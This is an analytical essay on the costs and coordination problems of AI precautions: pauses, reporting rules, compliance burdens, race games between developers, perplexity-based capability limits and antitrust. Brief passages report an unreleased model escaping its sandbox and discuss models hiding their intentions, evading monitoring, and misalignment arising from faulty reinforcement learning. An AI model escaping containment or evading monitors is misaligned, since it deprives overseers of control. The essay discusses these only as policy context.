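Precautions carry risks of their own. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and several earlier articles, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle, which rules out any step that might cause serious damage, rules out every option, including inaction, because bans can cause serious damage too. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid its risks will burn more coal and gas, which also do harm. A government that keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker proves it safe leaves patients with the disease. OECD's *The PP and innovation*, a chapter on the precautionary principle in energy policy, cites Sunstein's argument that the principle leads to paralysis and adds that this applies especially when officials use it to decide whether to allow a technology rather than how to introduce it.

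Sunstein thought people miss this problem because they consider only some of the risks. They fear dangers that come easily to mind, and they mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain. If a chatbot harms a teenager, the family can testify, but nobody can identify the patient who would have lived if a model had helped find a drug a year sooner. For catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, Sunstein still accepted a narrower precautionary principle that gives special weight to the worst case, provided that officials also count the costs and dangers of the precaution.

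The philosopher Neil Manson made a related objection in 2002. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a precaution, a critic can always invent a story in which the precaution causes a catastrophe. In one of Manson's examples, cutting carbon emissions damages the economy and eventually leads to nuclear war. Nobody can prove that this won't happen, so the principle requires both cutting emissions and not cutting them. A critic of AI safety testing could just as easily invent a story in which a week of tests delays the model that would have spotted an engineered virus in time.

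### Steel's reply

Steel's consistency test answers both objections by applying the same standard of evidence to the danger and the remedy. Suppose a government acts only on threats whose main steps someone has already observed. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid, the earlier example of a realistic danger, meets that standard. The virus story does not, because it depends on an outbreak in one particular week that only one unreleased model could detect. The government can therefore require the test without contradicting itself. Resnik's version of the principle sets a similar condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wants scientific grounds for calling a threat plausible, such as precedent, analogy or a coherent explanation, although a plausible threat may still be very unlikely.

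Drastic remedies are less likely to pass the test. A permanent ban on frontier AI would very probably delay some useful medicines, and the evidence for that delay is at least as good as the evidence for many of AI's dangers. Steel replies that the remedy must be proportionate, so the government should look for a milder precaution.

Sometimes, though, both dangers are well established. Steel's tests may then rule out every version of the principle that recommends the precaution, and officials have to compare the two harms directly. Japan faced such a choice in 2011.

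### Japan after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. Within 14 months Japan had stopped producing nuclear power. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated how many people died because of the shutdown. They summarise the work in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

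Utilities replaced the lost power with imported fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. Prices rose by around 10 per cent in regions that had used almost no nuclear power, and by up to 40 per cent in regions that had relied on it heavily. Because the state regulated household prices closely, the economists could attribute these differences to supply rather than demand. They compared each place with itself a year earlier, such as Tokyo in January 2012 with Tokyo in January 2011, and found that people used less electricity a month or two after a price rise, especially in winter. They also found that cold weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive.

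They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28 per cent of the population. The brief lists 1,232 deaths from the evacuation after the accident and a projected 130 from radiation in the long run, with none directly from radiation so far. The total of 1,362 is slightly higher than the estimate for the cities, so the conclusion that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on extending that estimate to the rest of the country. If the rate of extra deaths was the same elsewhere, the national total would be about 4,600.

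The shutdown's benefit lay in the future accidents it might have prevented, so the toll of the accident that had already happened is not quite the right comparison. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, the shutdown would have had to avert more than three disasters like Fukushima in four years. Japan had had one in about 45 years of commercial nuclear power, so this is very unlikely, even if the tsunami showed that the reactors were more dangerous than people had thought.

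The government also ran campaigns asking people to save electricity, which must have looked almost free. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different savings targets and found that the campaigns significantly increased deaths, especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. Most of the saving was not motivated by money. Neidell and his co-authors had found little effect in hot weather, so the two studies seem to have identified separate ways in which saving electricity killed people.

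The shutdown was also slow to undo. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. It had restarted nine since 2015, according to *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*, an article in the industry outlet World Nuclear News about the 2019 version of the study.

These deaths are evidence against an expensive precaution whose cost did not appear in the government's budget, not against precautions in general. The tsunami had flooded the plant's backup generators, several of which were in basements. Moving them to higher ground beforehand would have cost very little compared with the accident or the shutdown.

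### Benefits that arrive later

A restriction on AI can also do harm by keeping something useful from people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which he assumes could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people now die every day. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

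In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second figure is how long people would live, on average, if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

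A government may also be able to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let p₀ be the risk of extinction from launching today and s the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which are 1/40 and 1/1,400. Bostrom shows that life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after a delay of

t = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)],

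or immediately if this number is negative. Here are some results from the formula:

| Fall in the risk each year | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays are best when safety research makes moderate progress. If it makes almost none, people die during the wait for little gain in safety, and if progress is very fast, the work is soon done. The acceptable risk is surprisingly high, though. Under the formula, if the danger falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19 per cent.

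Bostrom's more detailed models assume that researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In these models, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. He also shows that a plan that responds to test results is better than a fixed launch date. But the tests in his model are crude. A single pass hardly helps to distinguish a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, which passes nine times in ten, from one with a 20 per cent chance, which passes eight times in ten.

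On Bostrom's assumptions, delaying superintelligence by a day leads to 170,000 deaths, or about 0.002 per cent of humanity. If the risk of extinction is 2 per cent, a test that causes a day's delay has to remove about a thousandth of that risk to be worthwhile. A month's delay has to remove about 3 per cent of it, and a year's delay about 39 per cent. This is a serious objection to long halts, but a much weaker one to tests that take days, and it hardly applies to a quarterly report that delays nothing.

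Delay may not even make AI safer. Gan separates the danger of each new advance from the danger of existing systems, which continues during a pause. If safety research achieves nothing in that time, a pause only adds months of exposure to those systems. For example, if they carry a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each month, a year's pause adds a risk of about 1.2 per cent. A pause helps only if research during it reduces later risks by more than the pause adds.

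In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is dismayed that Bostrom's argument counts only people who are alive now, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade others to care about future generations. Bostrom states this limit openly and leaves the wider question for later work, but Häggström thinks he should be held responsible for what he chooses to publish first. Leaving out future people makes a great difference because anyone who counts them will accept a longer delay, as in Tomasik's case for going slowly.

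Häggström also doubts that many people would accept a 20 per cent, or even a 1 per cent, chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for some reluctance to gamble in his later models, which lengthens the best delays, but he does not ask people what they want. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, such as moving AI research into secret military programmes.

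### Temporary limits and growing agencies

One item on that list is a pause that is meant to be short but never ends. The 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* estimates a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society will adopt open-ended restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

The essay describes three ways this could happen. A government could write an indefinite ban into law, as many have done for human cloning. It could keep extending a temporary one, as Germany did after Fukushima, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of a plan to phase it out. Or it could set conditions so strict that nobody can meet them. The essay's example is the United States, where building a nuclear plant is legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990.

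A precaution that looks cheap might be especially likely to turn out costly in AI, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is not hiding its intentions. If a pause ends only when developers supply that proof, it may last for decades. Chips and methods would improve in the meantime, so lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in capability, and that prospect would make officials more reluctant to lift it.

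Some temporary restrictions have been lifted. Scientists stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed them under safety rules, and the United States lifted its 2014 moratorium on funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The essay describes the 1958 halt to nuclear tests as a temporary measure that became permanent through the treaty of 1963. But that halt collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty.

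Even a modest chance that a pause becomes permanent greatly increases its expected burden. If a six-month halt has a 20 per cent chance of lasting ten years, its expected length is 2.4 years, almost five times the planned length. A fixed expiry date reduces this risk, but only if the halt ends unless lawmakers vote to renew it. A halt that continues until a committee is satisfied offers much less protection against becoming permanent.

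The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such a committee would ever be satisfied. In *This Time Is Always Different*, a 2026 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he says that people have often blocked big changes for fear of huge losses, and that the regions where they succeeded have on average done badly. He knows of no committee that had the power to hold back such a change until it seemed good, and then allowed it. Agencies do regularly allow single products after holding them back for review, such as the new medicines they approve every year. Hanson's claim is more plausible for whole technologies, though American officials relaxed the recombinant DNA rules as experience accumulated, which is a partial counterexample.

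Hanson (2026), in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, explains why a light rule might become a heavy one. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today will cost $100,000 in three years, which thousands of organisations will be able to afford. To keep control of it, a regulator will have to watch more and more companies and countries, and eventually ordinary computers. Hanson adds that agencies tend to expand even when technology and public opinion stay the same, and that no clear line separates AI from other software.

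The American reporting proposal, for example, could become costly without any new law. In 2023 the essay on indefinite pauses put the price of 10^24 operations at about $1 million. At that price, a training run at the proposal's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost about $6 million after a decade. A rule written for at most fifteen companies could then cover hundreds, unless officials raise the threshold.

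Hanson's argument fits a regime meant to control a capability forever better than one that only requires reports about the most powerful current models. He also considers that narrower approach, and replies that if regulation held the leaders back, more and more developers would catch up and fall under the rules. A duty to report does not hold anyone back, so this reply does not apply to it.

Hanson also argues that people learn to control AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. One of his readers objected that more time could improve safety even without new discoveries, because companies in less of a hurry would make fewer careless mistakes and could apply what they already know.

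Critics who expect a light duty to lead to a heavy one should count only how much the light duty raises that chance. If a reporting rule raises the chance of a harmful licensing system from 10 to 12 per cent, they should attribute to the rule only 2 per cent of the harm that licensing would do. The rule could also lower the chance of heavy regulation. Reports might show that the models are less dangerous than people feared, or prevent an accident that would have led a frightened legislature to pass a much harsher law.

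### Paperwork and false comfort

Complying with a rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an average "high-risk" system, such as software for choosing job applicants, would cost about €170,000 to supply. It expected compliance to add €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance to add another €3,000 to €7,500, a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the supply cost.

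The Center for Data Innovation, which later criticised the American reporting rule, gave much higher figures the same year. It predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system might pay up to €400,000. Most of that would go on a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing and checking products. The study behind the Commission's figures had estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. A maker of medical devices already has such a system, but a start-up probably does not. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on that study, replied that the Center had misread it in arriving at €31 billion. The study's highest estimates applied only to high-risk systems at companies that were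 not already doing any of the required work.

All these figures are forecasts based on a draft of the Act. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also contains duties for general-purpose models that the estimates leave out. The figures still show how a fixed cost can favour large firms. A bill of €400,000 is 4 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in €10 million a year, but 0.004 per cent for one that takes in €10 billion.

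Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small companies, or by covering only the most expensive training runs. The American proposal did the latter, and its requirement of about 333 hours of paperwork a year would hardly have protected the leading developers from competition. But an exempt small company can also build something dangerous, and a growing one may try to stay just below the threshold.

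A rule can also make people feel safer than they are. Bostrom warns of "safety theater", in which badly designed rules slow down useful products and occupy staff with forms without reducing the real risks. The false confidence can do more harm than the wasted time. In the earlier example, passing the poor test lowers the estimated chance that a system is dangerous from 30 to 26 per cent. If a dangerous system does damage of 100, the expected damage falls from 30 to 26. But if customers see the pass as a guarantee and use the system twice as much, the expected damage rises to about 52, which is more than it would have been without the test.

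Abolishing the test might not help, because companies would still tell customers that their products are safe. It would be better to publish what the test can and cannot detect, and to avoid any official seal that suggests more. A reporting rule is less likely to mislead people, as long as nobody presents a filed report as approval. Regulators can also check whether their tests detect anything, for example by giving the testers models with known faults.

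### Building resilience instead

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to avoid many of these drawbacks through *resilience*, which means making society better at withstanding harm. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Nonproliferation becomes harder to enforce as models get cheaper and knowledge spreads, so it needs increasingly intrusive controls. It also concentrates power in a few companies and leaves everyone dependent on a few models, so a single flaw could affect the whole economy.

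Their argument depends partly on the claim that some misuse is easier to stop outside the model. A request for a persuasive email could serve marketing or fraud, and the model lacks the context to distinguish them. The email provider can see that the message is going to thousands of strangers and links to a suspicious site. Email filters also stop fraudsters who write their own messages or use a model that no regulator controls. Software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences.

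Such defences are dual-purpose policies in Chisholm and Clarke's sense, because they also protect people against human criminals and natural disasters. But hospitals have to pay to replace old computers, and DNA screening delays some legitimate orders. Defenders may also be slower than attackers. A software company can publish a fix within a day, but a water company may take months to install it.

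Resilience is least reassuring for a catastrophe that happens quickly or leaves nobody to recover and learn from it. Strong defences might stop a dangerous AI system before it does much damage, but someone who thinks extinction is a realistic possibility will also want some measures at the source. Many cheap measures serve both approaches. For example, hospitals and power companies can use a company's report about a dangerous capability to decide what to prepare for.

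The OECD suggests a similar middle course between banning a technology and ignoring it. It imagines a regulator with today's knowledge of climate science deciding whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator might ban it because of global warming, and so prevent the escape from poverty that industry made possible. The OECD would instead have the regulator try small pilots, or allow the engine and review its effects periodically. Those steps keep later choices open, but they help only if officials can still change course once a whole economy depends on the engine.

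### A test of cheapness

Before anyone calls an AI measure cheap, they should be able to answer four questions:

| Question | Quarterly reports on the largest training runs | A six-month halt to frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| What is the total cost? | A few weeks' work per company, plus the cost of protecting its secrets | Delayed benefits, idle equipment and enforcement |
| Who pays? | A few of the largest developers | Developers, their customers and patients who might have had earlier cures |
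| How easily can it be undone? | Easily, if it has an expiry date | With difficulty, if developers must first prove their models safe |
| What does it displace? | A little staff time | Useful research, including safety research on new models |

The answers can change the decision. The earlier $50 million testing programme would remove 5 per cent of the risk of a $100 billion disaster, which gives a threshold probability of 1 per cent. Suppose the programme also causes delays that cost $100 million in lost benefits, takes experts away from other safety work worth $30 million, and has a 10 per cent chance of growing into a permanent scheme that wastes $700 million, an expected cost of $70 million. The full cost is then $250 million, and the threshold rises to 5 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2 per cent should now oppose the programme, though someone who puts it at 20 per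 cent should still support it.

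## When can rival developers or states coordinate cheaply?

How much a developer loses by holding back depends on what its rivals do. If every leading company delays its next model by six months, none of them loses customers to the others. If only one company delays, it bears the whole commercial loss, and the delay may barely reduce the danger because its rivals are still building similar models. States that compete over AI face the same problem.

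### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between racing and restraint, and racing makes a disaster more likely. This table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for a developer, counting both its profits and the risk it faces:

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both restrain, and neither would then gain by racing, because 3 is less than 4. But a developer that expects its rival to race should race too, because 2 is more than 0. Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), which is 2 + q. Restraint is better only if

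4q > 2 + q, which is the same as q > 2/3.

A developer that gives its rival a 60 per cent chance of restraint should therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if a stated condition is met, such as the rival verifiably doing the same. A developer that makes one gets a payoff of 4 if the rival restrains and 2 if it races, which averages 2 + 2q, where q is the probability that the rival restrains. Making the commitment and checking on the rival reduce this payoff by k, so the developer does better than by racing if q is greater than k. If q is 0.2, a conditional commitment is better than racing as long as k is below 0.2, while unconditional restraint is worse than racing by 1.4.

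The rival may cheat, though. If a racing rival escapes detection with probability d, the developer restrains alone and gets 0 instead of 2. The gain from the commitment becomes

q − 2d(1 − q) − k.

With k at 0.1, the gain over racing is:

| Chance that the rival restrains | Cheating always detected (d = 0) | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | Never detected (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.70 | −1.50 |
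| 50% | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If a developer cannot detect violations, its conditional commitment amounts to unconditional restraint with an added burden. Better checking helps most when trust is moderate. Cutting d from 0.5 to 0.1 turns a loss into a gain if q is 50 per cent, but if q is 20 per cent the developer should race at either value of d.

Two conditional commitments can also deadlock. If each developer waits for the other to stop, both keep racing and neither has broken its promise. They can prevent this by holding talks to agree on a common starting date and on what counts as restraint.

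Suppose instead that a developer racing alone gets 5 rather than 3, perhaps because a short lead would let it dominate the market. Racing is then worth 2 + 3q, which is more than the 4q from restraint whatever q is. A conditional commitment also does worse than racing if the rival would restrain regardless, so it can work only if the rival's restraint is conditional too. A developer that cheats then gets 5 if it escapes detection and 2 if the rival notices at once and starts racing, so it expects 2 + 3d. This is less than the 4 it gets by keeping its word only if d is below two-thirds. Honest developers need checks to reassure them in the original game, and here the checks must also deter them from cheating. A guaranteed penalty of more than 1 for racing alone would deter cheating too.

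### Steps that are cheap even if rivals race

Talks, incident-reporting channels and verification research mostly add to k and do not require anyone to stop building. If the danger turns out not to be real, the parties have lost some staff time and money, though the incident reports may still have helped them fix ordinary faults. If a rival defects, the others can carry on with their own work. A company that reports its accidents while its rivals hide theirs may lose some customers, but it does not fall a generation of models behind. A unilateral pause, by contrast, delays the benefits of AI if the danger is not real, and lets rivals take the lead if they keep building.

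*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) separates these kinds of steps. It calls first for outside evaluators with employee-like access to every frontier company, then for limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democracies, and finally for coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Their job includes checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which makes it easier for rivals to trust the company. In the game's terms, Anthropic lowered d for its rivals without slowing its own models, though it gave up some privacy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) also welcomes an incident hotline between the United States and China, which the two governments can use without trusting each other much.

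### When the danger does not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large shared danger might not make everyone careful. Tan models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms both players regardless of who causes it.

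In a simplified example, the prize is worth 10, and deployment has a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 100. A player who deploys first expects half of 10 minus half of 100, which is −45. A player who waits while the rival deploys expects −50, so deploying first is better by 5. If each player would lose 1,000 instead, the figures would be −495 and −500, and the difference would still be 5, because the loss from the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes this region larger, because deployment then carries an expected loss under more conditions and the players still deploy.

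The example assumes that the rival will deploy whatever happens. If both could hold back and get 0, neither would choose −45. As Tan explains, Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached this more hopeful result in 2025 by modelling the choice before the race begins. They found that mutual restraint is stable if the expected loss from the risk is greater than the advantage of moving first, as in the example, where the loss is 50 and the advantage is 5. The two models differ mainly in whether the players can still influence each other's decisions. This is a reason to set up talks and verification early, since they are useless once each side is sure that the other will deploy.

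Sometimes rivals don't need an agreement. Suppose a developer that restrains alone in the original game gets 2.5 instead of 0, because it can copy its rival's methods later and avoids adding a second source of danger. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If the danger is imaginary, each might get 5 by racing, and an agreement would make them worse off.

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is to impose liability only on the player who deploys, since a penalty that rivals do not share does not cancel out. In the simplified example, a liability above 10 in the event of a catastrophe would remove the advantage of going first. In Tan's full model, the liability must at least equal the combined loss to both players, which is twice the loss to one. Nobody could collect after an extinction, but Tan argues that the threat would still deter developers who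 cannot tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable. The other way is to share the prize, and going first would bring no advantage if the winner had to give the loser half.

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, but events in 2026 so far suggest otherwise. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later said that a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has also disclosed a training delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). These companies evidently did not believe that a short delay would lose them everything. They might behave as Tan predicts if they thought the next model would decide the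 race.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

A pause can also be conditional on evidence of danger. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. All of them would resume after they had studied the problem, taken precautions and met agreed safety thresholds. Outside testers had concluded that the versions of GPT-4 and Claude they examined lacked such capabilities, so the plan was for the future. The paper described four versions, which relied on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, or the law.

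If the danger isn't real and the tests are accurate, the scheme costs little more than the tests. But a false alarm makes every developer pause. Suppose each of five developers has a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm each year. If each paused only for its own alarms, there would be one needless company pause every five years on average. If all five paused whenever one had an alarm, there would be about one needless company pause a year. Alaga and Schuett therefore wanted a very high threshold for pausing, but they also wanted to avoid missing dangerous models, and they left open how to balance the two.

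If rivals defect, the developer that reported the failure is the only one to stop, and it has also told its competitors that the capability is within reach. A developer that fears this outcome has a reason to test less thoroughly, because it would then be less likely to find a failure. A shared auditor that tests every company's models would reduce the problem and could pass on warnings without the companies negotiating directly.

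Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals at a staff meeting in September 2026. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that consensus might be hard to reach. A pause that required both a failed test and verified restraint by rivals would require little sacrifice if the danger were unreal or if rivals refused. But if rivals refused, it would also do nothing about the danger, so the small sacrifice is not enough to recommend it.

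### A common limit on capability

In November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

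Their suggested yardstick came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words or word fragments that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n].

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20, which falls to 10 if the probability rises to one in 10. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

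Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of common limits but saw drawbacks in basing them on loss. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

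Kaplan also objects that companies could respond to a limit by making a model's loss look worse, which they could easily do without making the model any weaker. They could also shift their efforts to reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly wants more attention paid to monitoring and to AI's share of the work of building new models.

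The formula means a company could easily manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text is infinite. An auditor would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one. In the two-developer game, manipulating the measure is a form of undetected cheating. If q is 0.5 and k is 0.1, the commitment is no longer worthwhile once d exceeds 0.4.

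Larsen and colleagues also worry that capability could jump suddenly after a pause, because companies would keep finding better training methods under the limit. The reward for breaking the limit, or for stealing a rival's methods, would grow while the limit lasted, so the lone racer's payoff in the game might rise from 3 to 5. They suggest restricting the development of new training methods as well, but inspectors would find ideas much harder to monitor than training runs. They still favour a limit on perplexity if a competent third party oversees it, because it would provide some extra time and the companies could improve the standard later.

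If the danger turns out not to be real, how far the limit sets companies back depends on how long it lasts. Delaying pretraining by a few months would set them back less than a full halt, since they could still improve their models in other ways. But a limit that stays until monitoring improves could last for years, like a pause that stays until safety is proven. If a rival breaks the limit, a company that keeps to it loses ground, and without an inspector it may not find out until the rival releases a better model.

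OpenAI and Anthropic gave up much less by exchanging data than they would have by accepting any limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing the figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return. Both companies gave away commercially valuable information, but neither had to slow down, and the figures are useful to anyone tracking AI progress even if the companies never agree on a limit.

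### Competition law and empty promises

Companies that agree to restrict what they produce may break competition law, even if they do it for safety. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that may harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) went further and called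 the request a ruse.

Antitrust suspicion of safety agreements is reasonable, because the members of a cartel also do better when all of them hold back, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether companies gain from lower risk or from higher prices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether existing law can already make this distinction or whether safety cooperation needs special protection. The cheapest measures, such as sharing incident reports or paying for verification research, raise the least concern because they do not restrict what anyone sells. A public offer to slow down if rivals do, however, could look like an invitation to collude. A legal requirement to slow down would avoid this problem, because companies would not have to reach an agreement with one another.

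Promises may also be uninformative. In the original game, even a developer that intends to race prefers a restrained rival, because its payoff is then 3 instead of 2. It would therefore promise restraint as readily as an honest developer, so the promise alone should not raise anyone's estimate of q. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The audits are the most useful part if outsiders conduct them and can publish what they find.

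Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for it to slow down. A leading company gains from an agreement that freezes everyone's position, which is a good reason not to let it write the terms. But its gain does not show that the terms would be bad for everyone else.

### Outsiders and heavier measures

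An agreement is harder to keep when there are more rivals. Suppose each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of showing restraint, and one defector is enough to spoil the result. The chance that all of them show restraint is 73 per cent with three rivals but just under 66 per cent with four, which is below the two-thirds that unconditional restraint requires.

States that stay outside an agreement may gain the most. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on them while seeking cooperation. This objection is stronger the longer the delay. If the members of an agreement are nine months ahead of the nearest outsider, a three-month delay leaves them six months ahead, but a one-year delay puts them behind. The members could agree that the delay ends if an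 outsider comes too close, but they would need good information about the outsider's progress, because a member that wanted to leave could exaggerate it.

The last objection is that preparing for restraint makes a drastic intervention more likely. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever warned in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping the technology would require "something like a global surveillance regime". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that by June 2026 OpenAI wanted an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. Tools for checking a modest agreement could also help enforce a severe one, so k should include any added chance of a needless halt.

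Preparation can also make a halt less harmful. Suppose preparation raises the chance of a needless worldwide halt from 5 to 8 per cent, but good verification lets governments lift the halt sooner, reducing its harm from 100 units to 60. The expected harm then falls from 5 units to 4.8. If verification did not shorten the halt, the expected harm would rise to 8. Much therefore depends on what the verification tools can do and who controls them. A device that confirms the size of a training run without revealing its contents gives a government less power than a device that can switch off a data centre from abroad.

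## Who should have to prove what?

An agreement between rival developers needs a rule for doubtful cases. Suppose two companies have promised to limit their training runs, and an inspector cannot tell from the records whether one of them went over the limit. That company can carry on if the inspector has to prove a breach, but it has to stop if it must prove that it kept its promise. Almost every AI policy measure raises the same problem, because someone has to lose when the evidence is inconclusive.

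### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The *burden of production* is the duty to offer some evidence on a point, and a party that offers none loses that point by default. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker to the required standard. In *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2010) explains that the burden of persuasion is fixed from the start of a trial, while the burden of production can shift between the sides as they answer each other. He adds a *tactical* burden, which no rule assigns. Each party decides whether it needs more evidence by judging how likely it is to lose without it.

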